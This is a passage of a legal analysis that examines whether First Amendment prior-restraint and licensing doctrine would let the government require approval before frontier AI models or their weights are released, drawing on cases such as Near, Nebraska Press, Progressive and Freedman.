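Mark and Scher agree about weights, which they compare to object code, but think the First Amendment likely protects the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss. *Bernstein* left open whether object code is protected, though Mark and Scher read it as rejecting protection. *Corley* protected object code shared between programmers. Mark and Scher's factual point, that nobody discusses a model parameter by parameter, is stronger. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also classify sharing weights as conduct.

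A developer could reply that some researchers download weights to study them, using software to work out what a model has learned. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit looked at how people in the field used the code, and a developer could offer similar evidence about these researchers. That evidence would help most with weights published for research, and much less with a commercial release to customers who never examine the weights.

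Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reverses Mark and Scher's ranking. Paradis argues that the weights deserve the strongest protection because they are data representing an enormous body of human writing that people selected and arranged. The algorithms are mere instructions in this account, so the government has more freedom to regulate their distribution. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the curation of other people's speech as expressive even when algorithms carry it out. Paradis's example is a model trained only on Fox News transcripts, which would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC.

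Paradis also thinks it doesn't matter that nobody can read weights, since nobody can read the numbers in a digital photograph without software either. The comparison is limited, because decoding a photograph gives back the picture someone took, while running a model produces new text that varies with the prompt. Paradis accepts that models transform their source material far more than ordinary compression does, but argues that the difference doesn't matter under existing doctrine.

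The argument that releasing a model is speech is stronger than the argument that strict scrutiny therefore applies. *Corley* accepted that code was speech but applied intermediate scrutiny because the law targeted what the code could do. Paradis also acknowledges that the Court in *NetChoice* left open whether strict scrutiny applied to the laws before it. A threshold of 10^26 operations would treat the Fox News model and the MSNBC model alike, so it is hard to see as a judgment on anyone's editorial choices.

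### Outputs and the people who read them

Even if weights are not speech, restricting them may violate the rights of people who want to use the model. Rozenshtein concedes this and compares it to a ban on selling a video game, which would be unconstitutional even though the game's object code is not itself speech. But Rozenshtein answers that most people use AI through the cloud and don't need the weights. This is a good defense of a law that restricts only weights, but not of the sample approval statute, which also blocks hosted access.

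Customers with hosted access receive only the model's answers, so whether hosted access counts as speech depends largely on whether the answers do. Salib, a legal scholar, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* that nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking when a model replies. He reasons that the model has no constitutional rights, and that its developer did not choose the words, could not have predicted them, and would reject many of the opinions they express. In his view, the user asked in order to hear something new, and is no more the author of the answer than if a person had given it.

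Salib would still give outputs some protection. People have an interest in hearing them, and when that is the interest at stake, the government needs only a "legitimate" and "bona fide" reason to regulate. People also use outputs as tools for making their own speech, as when a model edits an essay, and restrictions on such tools get intermediate scrutiny. Salib expects sensibly designed rules against deadly outputs to survive on either theory.

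Barthold (2026) also starts from listeners' rights in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it threw out a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book, because a seller who is liable for the contents of every book will stock fewer, leaving the public with less to read. Barthold infers that the government cannot avoid readers' rights by regulating the AI company instead. He adds that the company exercises editorial control, as a newspaper does, when it selects training data and sets guardrails.

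Barthold's precedents seem a better fit than Salib's most lenient test. The wording of that test matches *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Court let the government keep a Belgian Marxist out of the country even though American academics wanted to hear him in person. Courts defer to the government much more on immigration than on what Americans may read at home. But the postcard law in *Lamont* singled out political propaganda, so the case gives a judge little guidance on a rule that holds back a model because it can attack a power grid.

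Mark and Scher take a middle position. They think courts will protect outputs as the speech of the person using the model, even when the wording surprises that person. This argument weakens the more a model acts without anyone reading its output. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), the Second Circuit denied First Amendment coverage to trading software designed to make users act without exercising their own judgment. An AI agent that breaks into a server unsupervised is more like that software than like a chatbot answering a history question.

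The first court to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech left the question undecided. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot over her teenage son's suicide, and the company asked the judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway of the federal trial court in Orlando refused on May 21, 2025. The company had compared its chatbot to protected media such as video games, but Conway wrote that what mattered was how the chatbot was similar to them. She added that the court was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", as Courthouse News quotes the order.

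Conway limited this statement to that stage of the case, though some accounts, including the headline of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), made it sound like a ruling that outputs are not speech. She also let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", according to AM 590 The Answer's *judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls the decision a "punt", which seems fair because a refusal to dismiss lets a case continue without deciding who is right. Barthold reports that the parties later settled.

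The part about users may help developers more than the part about outputs hurts them, because it suggests that a company challenging the approval statute could rely on its customers' rights even if it has no speech claim of its own. That makes the First Amendment much harder for the government to avoid in a case about hosted access than in one about weights alone.

### When a rule about danger is a rule about content

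If releasing a model counts as speech, courts would mainly apply intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law and strict scrutiny to a content-based one. The sample approval statute's computing threshold is content-neutral. Its ground for refusal, "unacceptable risk", is harder to classify because an agency could measure that risk in very different ways.

The statute would let the agency refuse to approve a model in each of three cases. If the agency connects the model to a practice network and refuses approval because the model breaks in, it has measured what the model can do. If it asks the model for instructions for making a nerve agent and has chemists grade the reply, its decision depends on the information that the words convey. If it refuses approval because the model is too good at persuading people to join a violent movement, it is close to ordinary censorship.

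Mark and Scher hope courts will treat safety testing as regulation of conduct. They contrast such testing with the behavior of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that changes the subject when users bring up the Tiananmen Square protests. But they admit that a court might well call the tests content-based, because language models mostly produce text, and that checks for biological weapons will probably require filtering text by subject. They also point out that training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations, and that safety training can worsen a model's political biases. A developer could therefore argue that a test with no political purpose would still change what models say about politics.

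*Corley* and the 2015 Texas ruling both support the content-neutral label, because each court accepted that the government was concerned with what the code could bring about. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), however, the government argued that a federal ban on material support to terrorist groups regulated conduct, and the Supreme Court disagreed in the case of an organization that wanted to teach two such groups about law and peaceful conflict resolution. It held that the ban regulated the organization's speech based on content, because whether the teaching was legal depended on what the teachers said.

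The Court upheld the ban anyway, without requiring the government to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher take this as a sign that a content-based AI rule could also survive, at least if it addresses a concrete danger such as help with biological weapons. They worry that some judges would find the loss of human control over AI too abstract.

A court would be more likely to treat the statute as content-neutral if it defined danger by a model's performance, such as the share of practice networks the model can break into unaided. Such a definition is easier to write for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, where much of the danger lies in what the model can explain. The government may therefore have the most trouble avoiding strict scrutiny when it regulates models to prevent biological attacks, which are among the risks it most wants to prevent.

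### Three branches for the sample approval statute

If a court decides that releasing a model is functional conduct rather than speech, it upholds the statute on any rational basis, without asking whether liability would be less restrictive. The developer can still argue under administrative law that the agency ignored evidence or exceeded its powers. Treating release as conduct is most plausible when the developer wants to publish weights and can't show that anyone uses them to communicate.

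A court could accept that releasing a model involves speech but treat the statute as content-neutral because the agency is responding to what models can do. It would then apply intermediate scrutiny, so the government would not have to prove that liability would fail. Challengers could still cite liability as evidence that the statute burdens far more speech than necessary, since a missed deadline keeps even a harmless model from everyone. Courts seem most likely to take this approach to the statute as a whole, because *Corley* and the Texas ruling both did and because hosted access involves users' rights.

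If the agency's decisions depend on what a model's answers convey, the approval requirement is content-based and strict scrutiny applies. The government must then prove that liability would be less effective than approval. The statute's loose wording makes it easier for a developer to show that the requirement is content-based, since the phrase "unacceptable risk" would let an official refuse a model because of its opinions.

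A court could also analyze the statute in two parts, treating the publication of weights as conduct and hosted access as speech. The government would then have more freedom to restrict the publication of weights, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

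## Why courts presume against advance approval

If releasing a model involves speech, the sample approval statute is a licensing rule for speech, and courts presume that such rules are unconstitutional. The presumption took its modern form in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), a case about a Minneapolis scandal sheet, in which the U.S. Supreme Court argued that the proper remedy for harmful publications was damages and punishment afterward.

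### *Near v. Minnesota*

In the fall of 1927, the newspaper *The Saturday Press* accused Minneapolis officials of protecting organized crime. It claimed that a Jewish gangster controlled the city's gambling and bootlegging, that police chief Frank Brunskill was taking part in graft, and that the county attorney knew and had done too little. The paper was also blatantly antisemitic. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Near v. Minnesota*, Brunskill stopped vendors from selling it, saying it was inciting a riot. The county attorney then went to court to shut the paper down.

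He relied on a 1925 state law that treated a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodical as a public nuisance. The law put the burden on the publisher to prove that the articles were true and that he had published them with good motives and for justifiable ends. After nine issues, a judge closed the paper and permanently barred its publishers from putting out another one like it under any name. Anyone who disobeyed risked a $1,000 fine or a year in jail.

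The U.S. Supreme Court struck down this use of the law 5–4 in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). In practice, a publisher who wanted to start again would have to satisfy a judge about the character of each new publication, which Chief Justice Hughes considered "the essence of censorship". Officials who believed the paper had lied about them could sue for libel, and the state could prosecute. "Subsequent punishment for such abuses as may exist is the appropriate remedy," Hughes wrote.

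Minnesota's highest court had upheld the law partly because libel prosecutions did not suppress scandal efficiently and the victims seldom went to court. A government defending AI approval would probably make the same argument about liability. Hughes did not dispute the state court's claim or ask for evidence. He reasoned that free speech law rests on the theory that a power to prevent publication would do more harm than scandal does. So a government can't justify a prior restraint merely by proving that liability deters poorly. But Hughes was comparing censorship with scandal, and censorship may be the lesser harm when the alternative is an attack that kills thousands of people.

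Hughes also allowed exceptions. The government could stop a wartime newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the location of troops, and it could act in advance against obscenity and incitement to violence. The troopship example is the most useful for AI, because a damages award would come too late for the soldiers. However, a sailing date is a single fact with an obvious military use, while a general-purpose model helps many people with harmless work and might help a few do something terrible.

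### From a presumption to a comparison

The phrase "heavy presumption" comes from *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had been sending a book wholesaler lists of titles it considered objectionable for readers under 18, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a system of prior restraint. It said it had tolerated such systems only when a court supervised them and ruled almost immediately on whether the restraint was valid. The sample approval statute has neither feature, since the agency decides alone and the developer cannot release its model while it sues.

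In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US decision-making on Vietnam. The Court held in a short unsigned opinion that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the ban. All nine justices wrote separately, so the case gives little guidance on what would have met that burden. The Court later observed that even though the government had asked only for a temporary ban while it studied the documents, its burden did not seem any lighter. An agency that wants 45 days to study an AI model before release is asking for much the same kind of ban.

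The closest case on whether a milder measure would do is *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered a restraint with a sympathetic purpose. In October 1975, police found six members of a family murdered in Sutherland, Nebraska, a town of about 850 people. They arrested Erwin Simants, who confessed. To protect his right to an impartial jury, a judge barred the press from reporting the confession and other incriminating facts until the court had chosen the jurors. Nebraska's highest court narrowed the order but kept most of it.

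The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Chief Justice Burger took his test from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, who had asked whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the restriction on speech. To apply it, Burger examined how much publicity to expect, whether other measures would reduce the effects of that publicity, and whether the order would work.

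Suppose an agency thinks a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people. Under Hand's formula, the discounted harm is a thousand deaths, which could justify quite a severe restriction. But Burger required more than multiplying the harm by its probability. He had little doubt that publicity could gravely harm a trial, yet he ruled against the order because nobody had shown the probability with the certainty that prior restraint cases require. The trial judge had found only that publicity *could* affect the jury. *Gag orders on the press*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, quotes Justice Blackmun as writing in 1994 that the harm must be "both great and certain".

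This is probably the government's hardest problem under the presumption. An agency testing a model that nobody outside the company has used can nearly always show only that harm is possible, and the worst harms are often the least certain. A court that insists on certainty would reject the approval statute in the cases where Hand's formula supports it most strongly.

In his second inquiry, Burger considered less restrictive alternatives. The trial judge could have moved the trial, postponed it, questioned jurors more carefully, instructed them to consider only the evidence in court, or kept them away from the news once they were sworn in. He could also have limited what lawyers, police and witnesses said. The judge had not found that these measures would fail, and the record contained no evidence that they would. Justice Powell, who joined the majority, wrote explicitly in a separate opinion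 that a restraint requires a showing that "no less restrictive alternatives are available".

In this respect, the presumption works like the least-restrictive-means test. But Burger's list of alternatives did not include punishing the newspapers afterwards. Most of them protected the trial without restricting the press at all. For AI, the equivalent would be measures such as fixing vulnerable computer systems or screening orders for dangerous biological materials. *Nebraska Press* therefore requires the government to consider alternatives, but it is weak authority for the claim that courts should prefer liability, which *Near* supports better.

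Burger also doubted that the order would work. The Nebraska court had limited power over news organizations elsewhere, and in such a small town rumors would spread anyway and might do more damage than accurate news. An approval rule has a similar weakness if a foreign developer can publish the weights of a comparable model. The government would need to show that holding back the American model prevents or at least delays the danger.

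The decision did not rule out restraints on the press in extreme cases. Three justices, in an opinion by Justice Brennan, would have ruled them out as a way to protect a fair trial, and two others were open to doing so. Justice Stevens agreed with most of Brennan's opinion and thought he might accept its conclusion in a later case. Justice White doubted that such orders could ever be justified but preferred to wait for more cases.

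### Do the reasons fit an AI model?

Courts presume against advance approval because of several practical objections to censorship, only some of which apply as strongly to an AI model as to a newspaper.

The first objection to advance approval is that it delays speech. Burger wrote that the threat of punishment "chills" speech, while a prior restraint "freezes" it, at least for a time. A fine or damages award normally takes effect only after the appeals are over, but a restraint takes effect at once. News loses much of its value within a few weeks. A model loses less, but its developer may lose customers to a competitor, and users miss out on whatever they would have written or learned with the model during the delay.

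With AI, however, delay can be the purpose of a rule. If a model is good at finding security flaws, a month's wait could let software companies fix the worst ones before attackers can use the model. The approval statute is hard to defend on this ground because its delay can run past the 45-day deadline, whether or not anyone is using the time to fix flaws.

Censors also have an incentive to refuse. An official may lose a career for approving a model that later causes a disaster, but will rarely hear about the good that a harmless model would have done had it not been refused. In *Bantam Books*, Justice Douglas complained that the commission resolved doubts against freedom of expression. His objection applies fully to an agency deciding whether a risk is "unacceptable". One reply is that officials should be cautious when a mistake could kill thousands, particularly since the developer profits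 from release and other people bear most of the danger. That is a good reason for an agency to be cautious, but it could still be cautious about the wrong things, such as a model's politics.

Douglas also objected that censorship bypasses the jury. A bookseller accused of a crime gets a jury trial and the other protections of criminal procedure, but the commission could condemn a book by a vote of five to four. A developer sued under the liability statute would usually get a jury, while the approval statute provides none and a court reviews only the agency's record. It is less clear how much a jury would improve the approval decision. Ordinary citizens are a useful check on officials who dislike a book, but they are not obviously good at predicting whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. They could judge better after an attack, when there is evidence of what happened.

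The last objection is that a censor suppresses speech before the public can judge it. If an agency refuses to approve a model, outside researchers may be unable to check whether the decision was right, because they can't use the model. The agency could reduce this problem by giving independent testers access, but the approval statute doesn't require it to.

The presumption against advance approval is easier to defend for hosted access than for published weights. The traditional preference for publishing first and correcting mistakes later depends on being able to correct them. A company that hosts a model can withdraw it if it proves dangerous, so letting the public judge it first carries fairly little risk, although some of the harm done in the meantime could be irreversible. Correction may not be possible for published weights, because nobody can recall them.

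### The argument that timing is not severity

The U.S. Supreme Court was more accepting of prior restraint in *Kingsley Books v. Brown* (1957), when it voted 5–4 to uphold a New York law that let officials ask a judge to stop the sale of an obscene book. The bookseller was entitled to a trial within a day of answering the complaint, and to a decision within two days of the end of the trial. Justice Frankfurter argued that the label "prior restraint" could not decide the case. He reasoned that a bookseller could go to prison under a criminal law for wrongly guessing that a book was legal, while the New York procedure let him find out whether a court considered it obscene before he faced any punishment.

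The same argument can be made for AI approval. A developer that releases a model under the sample liability statute may discover two years later that it owes $800 million. A developer with an agency's approval knows it may lawfully release its model, although approval alone would not protect it from ordinary tort suits. A small company might reasonably prefer a clear answer in 45 days to an open-ended risk of bankruptcy.

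*Kingsley Books* gives the sample approval statute only limited support, however. The New York law applied to books already on sale, put a judge in charge, and guaranteed a quick decision. It was closer to an injunction than to a rule requiring permission to publish. In *Bantam Books*, the Court cited the New York law as an example of a restraint that was tolerable because a judge supervised it.

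*Times Film Corp. v. Chicago* (1961) is a better precedent for an approval rule. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to strike down a city requirement that exhibitors submit films before showing them, holding that there is no absolute freedom to show every kind of film at least once. But the film company had challenged the whole idea of advance submission, so the Court did not rule on Chicago's standards for approving films. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) later imposed procedural limits on such schemes. Under these cases, an approval rule is not automatically invalid, even if the presumption applies.

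### The hydrogen bomb article

The closest precedent on information that could contribute to a catastrophe is *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article's technical details. The department replied that parts of the article contained secret nuclear data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which forbids disclosing such data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

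Judge Robert Warren, of the federal trial court, found that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industrial base and many skilled scientists. Morland and his editors argued that the information was already public. Warren accepted that some of it was, but found that the article explained key concepts that no public source had described correctly. He relied partly on an affidavit from the physicist Hans Bethe.

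Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage freedom of the press, but a later correction was possible, whereas wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war that nobody could undo. He called this a "disparity of risk". He offered to appoint a panel of five mediators, and when the two sides did not agree to mediation, he issued a preliminary injunction against the technical passages. To his knowledge, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

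Warren distinguished the Pentagon Papers case on three grounds: the documents in that case described events three to twenty years old, the government had shown little risk beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had authorized an injunction. He then compared the bomb design to the troop movements in *Near*, reasoning that machines had largely replaced soldiers and that a nuclear war could begin without warning.

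The government could use much of this reasoning to defend requiring approval before AI models are released. Warren found it sufficient that the article would speed up someone who already had most of what was needed to build a bomb, without proof that it would cause a war or even that it was enough to build one. The same kind of speedup is the main worry about models that help with biological weapons. Warren also let the size of the disaster make up for its uncertainty, which Hand's formula allows and *Nebraska Press* seems not to. He did not ask whether the threat of prosecution would have been enough to deter publication.

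A developer would answer that Warren's order was far narrower than the approval statute, because the magazine could have published everything except the disputed passages. The government also had to go to court and persuade a judge, who read the article and had expert evidence about those passages. Under the approval statute, a developer can't release any part of its model until the agency agrees, even if the agency has found nothing wrong with it. Congress had also defined the forbidden nuclear data by subject, whereas "unacceptable risk" could mean almost anything.

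No higher court decided whether Warren was right. The government gave up after other newspapers published the secret information during the case, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. The case was then moot because there was no secret left to protect. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, as *The H-Bomb Case* recounts, and the magazine ran the article unaltered in November. Morland later wrote that most people who remember the case wrongly believe he published instructions for building a bomb in a garage.

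The case therefore produced only a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which other courts need not follow. The way the case ended also supports Burger's concern about whether restraints work. If one reporter could piece the design together, others could too, and a court order against a single magazine did not stop them. A frontier model is harder to reproduce than an article because training it takes enormous computing power, so a restraint on its weights might stay effective longer.

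### When a request counts as a restraint

The government can sometimes keep something from the public without a statute. In *Bantam Books*, the wholesaler received at least 35 notices from the commission, and a police officer usually came by afterwards to ask what he had done. He could legally have ignored the notices, but he returned the unsold books to their publishers. The Court held that his compliance was not voluntary, because people do not lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

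Justice Harlan dissented, partly because a substantial publisher with good lawyers could ignore the commission's advice and defend its book in court. The majority still allowed law enforcement officers to consult a distributor privately if they were genuinely trying to help it comply with a valid law.

The Court returned to this question in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, who headed New York's financial regulator, allegedly told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would be less interested in pursuing some of the company's regulatory violations if it stopped insuring gun groups, especially the NRA. The justices unanimously allowed the NRA's lawsuit to proceed. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, someone could reasonably understand as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. An offer of leniency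 can count as such a threat. The Court assumed that the NRA's allegations were true and did not decide whether they were.

The Congressional Research Service lists four factors that several appeals courts consider: the official's wording and tone, the official's regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. These factors lead to different results for different parts of the federal practice in 2026.

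The executive order's early-access window looks like persuasion when read alone, because it offers government testing and sets no penalty for refusing. The letter that took Anthropic's models offline, by contrast, was a direct order, so a court would not need to rely on *Bantam Books* to recognize the government's role.

The request that OpenAI limit its launch is the difficult case. The government had regulatory power and had used it against a competitor two weeks earlier. OpenAI had planned an open launch but complied, which suggests it may have felt it had little choice. But the public does not know exactly what officials said or whether they mentioned consequences. If OpenAI sued, the known facts might be enough for the case to go forward, but it would probably need the officials' messages or testimony about them to win.

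It would also have to show that the government was trying to suppress speech. Vullo allegedly wanted to weaken an advocacy group, and the Rhode Island commission objected to what the books contained. Officials who wanted time to test a model's hacking abilities could say they had no interest in the views expressed in its output. That argument seems stronger for a short delay with a clear technical purpose than for an indefinite delay with no stated purpose.

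Critics of the federal practice think its informality makes it worse than ordinary licensing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it a "licensing system in disguise". Cato opposes an approval system like the Food and Drug Administration's, but argues that one would at least have published reasons, appeals and oversight by Congress. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate privately to get the restrictions on its models lifted. Londono (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that unclear limits on the government's power to sanction AI companies put protected expression at risk.

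There is also a serious case for government intervention. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, a blog post Zvi wrote before the executive order, discusses the White House's refusal to let Anthropic give more companies access to Mythos. He argues that defenders urgently need a head start against AI-assisted cyberattacks, and that a well-designed approval system for the few most capable models is a good idea and may already be necessary. He expects the improvised version to be much worse, because it favors well-connected companies and makes planning difficult.

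Zvi also gives reasons to think some cooperation is voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary arrangements, and companies take part because they find the tests useful. The main US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had agreements with five large developers, and at the time its tests had no direct consequences and had not noticeably slowed releases. This evidence would help the government in court, but it would help less once a company had seen what could happen to a developer that released a model the government considered dangerous.

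A company that proves coercion may still get little relief from a court. When the NRA's case returned to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, the court found in July 2025 that Vullo was immune from the claim for damages because the law had not been clearly established in those circumstances, according to Midpage's summary. An AI developer would more likely seek an injunction against further pressure, but a delay as short as OpenAI's could end before a judge ruled.

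## What a licensing scheme needs to survive in court

Courts presume that a rule requiring advance approval of speech is unconstitutional, but the government can overcome the presumption. Cities still license parades and adult bookstores. Maryland rewrote its film licensing law after the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in 1965, which let the state's censors keep working until 1981. Whether a scheme survives depends largely on how fast officials must decide, what standard they must apply, and whether the government or the applicant has to go to court. A drafter can change all three, so some of the sample approval statute's faults can be fixed.

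### The Freedman safeguards

The procedural rules come from the Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to the state's Board of Censors. Maryland prosecuted him, though it conceded that the board would have licensed the film. The Court let him challenge the whole scheme even though he had never applied for a license, and it reversed his conviction. An AI developer would therefore probably not have to apply and be refused before challenging an approval rule.

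Justice Brennan reasoned that because a censor's business is to censor, a censor may care less about free speech than an independent court does. Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case. Brennan therefore required three safeguards. First, the censor must prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film. Second, the censor must either grant a license or go to court within a brief period fixed in advance. Any ban in the meantime must last no longer than a sound decision requires. Third, the court must rule promptly, because even a provisional refusal can discourage a theater from showing a film.

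Maryland's law had none of these safeguards. The board had no deadline for its decision. If it refused a license, the exhibitor had to sue and persuade a judge while the ban stayed in force. In the only reported case that showed how long an appeal took, the first ruling came after four months and the final one after six.

Brennan declined to set rigid time limits. Theaters schedule films well in advance, so he suggested that a state could let distributors submit them early enough to finish any litigation before opening night. An AI law could similarly let a developer submit a nearly finished model while still building the product around it, though the agency would have to check that later training had not changed the results.

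Later cases give a rough idea of what counts as brief. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Supreme Court rejected a Chicago ordinance that allowed 50 to 57 days to pass before the city had to go to court and did not assure a prompt ruling afterwards. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Court upheld a customs law on obscene imports by reading into it deadlines of 14 days for the government to start a case and 60 more for the court to finish it.

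### When fewer safeguards are enough

The Court has relaxed these rules for officials who do not judge the content of speech. *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990) concerned licenses for sexually oriented businesses. The police chief had 30 days to decide, but could not issue a license until health, fire and building inspectors had approved the premises, and the inspectors had no deadline. Six justices agreed that this licensing process was invalid, but FindLaw's *Does the Guarantee of a Prompt Judicial Decision Apply to Adult Business* counts at least four positions among the nine on how far *Freedman* applied. Three of the six wanted all the *Freedman* safeguards. The other three, led by Justice O'Connor, required only a decision within a reasonable fixed time and the possibility of prompt court review.

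O'Connor gave two reasons for letting Dallas leave it to the applicant to go to court. The city was checking general qualifications, not judging particular books or films. And an applicant whose whole business depends on a license has a strong incentive to sue, unlike a theater owner with a small stake in one film. The reasoning about incentives applies fairly well to frontier AI, since a developer may have spent billions of dollars on its model, although it may hesitate to sue an agency that will also judge its next one. The reasoning about qualifications applies poorly, because the agency has to make a difficult judgment about a particular model.

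The Supreme Court went further in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), holding unanimously that a content-neutral permit scheme for a public forum does not need the *Freedman* safeguards. Such a scheme still needs standards clear enough to guide the official and let a court review the decision. Chicago required a permit for park events with more than 50 people, and a group that wanted to hold rallies for legalizing marijuana challenged the rule. The Park District had to decide within 28 days at most and could refuse only on listed grounds.

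A park needs a permit system because two rallies can't use the same lawn at the same time. Releasing one AI model doesn't interfere with releasing another, so the government would lack this ordinary reason for requiring a permit if it tried to extend *Thomas* to AI.

The Supreme Court's *City of Littleton, Colorado v. Z. J. Gifts D-4* (2004) settled a question that *FW/PBS* had left open, which was whether a license applicant is entitled to a prompt court decision or only to prompt access to a court. The city argued that it owed an adult bookstore only prompt access. The Court held that the store was entitled to a prompt decision from the court, but that Colorado's ordinary procedures were good enough because judges could speed up a case when necessary. According to Quimbee's *City of Littleton, Colorado v. Z.J. Gifts D-4, L.L.C*, the ordinance usually gave the city 40 days and listed eight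 circumstances that required a refusal, such as an underage applicant or a false statement on the form. The Court relied on these criteria being reasonably objective and unrelated to content.

If an AI approval rule is content-based, its drafter should assume that all the *Freedman* safeguards apply. If it is content-neutral, the drafter can probably leave the burden of suing on the developer, but the rule still needs a deadline, a clear standard and access to a court that can act quickly.

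### Limits on official discretion

The leading case on the need for a clear standard is *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988). A newspaper wanted to put coin-operated newsracks on the sidewalks of Lakewood, Ohio. The city required an annual permit, which the mayor could refuse for almost any stated reason or grant on whatever terms he thought necessary and reasonable. The Supreme Court struck down these rules 4–3, without requiring the newspaper to show that the mayor had abused his power. It feared that a newspaper would soften its coverage to please the mayor, and that without a standard judges could not tell a legitimate refusal from retaliation.

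Lakewood asked the Court to presume that the mayor would act in good faith. The Court answered that any limits on his discretion had to appear in the law's text, a binding interpretation or a well-established practice. A developer can't hold officials to a standard it has never seen, so a federal framework like the one Conner described in October as still unpublished would almost certainly fail this test if it were binding and releasing a model were speech.

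The *Lakewood* rule covers only licensing that is closely connected with expression. The Court contrasted newsracks with building permits. A mayor could spitefully deny a newspaper a permit for a printing plant, but building permits are rarely an effective tool of censorship. Hosted access to a model that answers political questions seems closer to the newsrack, especially because the same few developers must return to the agency with each new model. Weights for a model that only designs computer chips would be closer to the printing plant.

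### Export licenses for code and gun files

Courts have come closest to applying these rules to technical licensing in export control cases. In *Bernstein*, the encryption case, the Ninth Circuit's since-withdrawn opinion was a straightforward application of *Freedman* and *Lakewood*, and it found the licensing procedure defective at almost every stage. Officials could refuse a license whenever an export might be inconsistent with US national security and foreign policy interests, with no more specific guidance. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline. The agency only had to resolve an internal appeal within "a reasonable time", and no court could review the final decision.

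The Texas trial court was more lenient in the 2015 case on printable guns. According to Midpage's summary, it found the export rule's procedures adequate, though Defense Distributed complained that officials had delayed or failed to answer its requests. The court also rejected the company's argument that terms such as "defense articles" were too vague, because the regulations defined them and let people seek a ruling on doubtful items.

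In 2016, the Fifth Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold this refusal to suspend the rule, without deciding whether the company was likely to win its First Amendment claim. The majority reasoned that having to wait would harm the company only temporarily if it later won, whereas files it posted in the meantime would stay online essentially forever, even if it lost. Judge Edith Jones dissented, arguing that the rule was a prior restraint without the safeguards that *Freedman* requires.

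The majority's reasoning applies directly to published weights, which nobody can recall either. A developer with a good constitutional argument might therefore have to keep its weights private for years while it litigates. The reasoning is weaker for hosted access, which a company can switch off if it loses. The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with *Freedman*, since almost any censor can say that publication, unlike delay, is irreversible.

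### Advertising, drugs and aircraft

A government lawyer might try to avoid the *Freedman* rules by calling model release commercial speech. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a New York ban on advertising promoting electricity use. The Court suggested in a footnote that the state might instead preview utilities' advertising campaigns, because commercial speech is so sturdy that "traditional prior restraint doctrine may not apply to it". In *Nutritional Health Alliance v. Shalala* (1998), the Second Circuit upheld a rule that gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to 540 days to review a health claim before it could appear on a dietary supplement's label.

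But the footnote is only a suggestion, and it would cover very little of what an AI company does. Commercial speech is, roughly, speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement for a chatbot subscription. Like a newspaper article, a chatbot's answer about the causes of the First World War does not become commercial speech because someone paid for it.

Drugs and aircraft are a more promising comparison, because courts normally treat their approval as regulation of conduct. The FDA stops a company from selling an unapproved pill, but the company can still publish the formula. The Federal Aviation Administration's certificates, as Mark and Scher describe them, cover an aircraft's design and the manufacture of copies, but a designer without a certificate can still publish the drawings. Both schemes control a physical object, and any restriction on speech is incidental.

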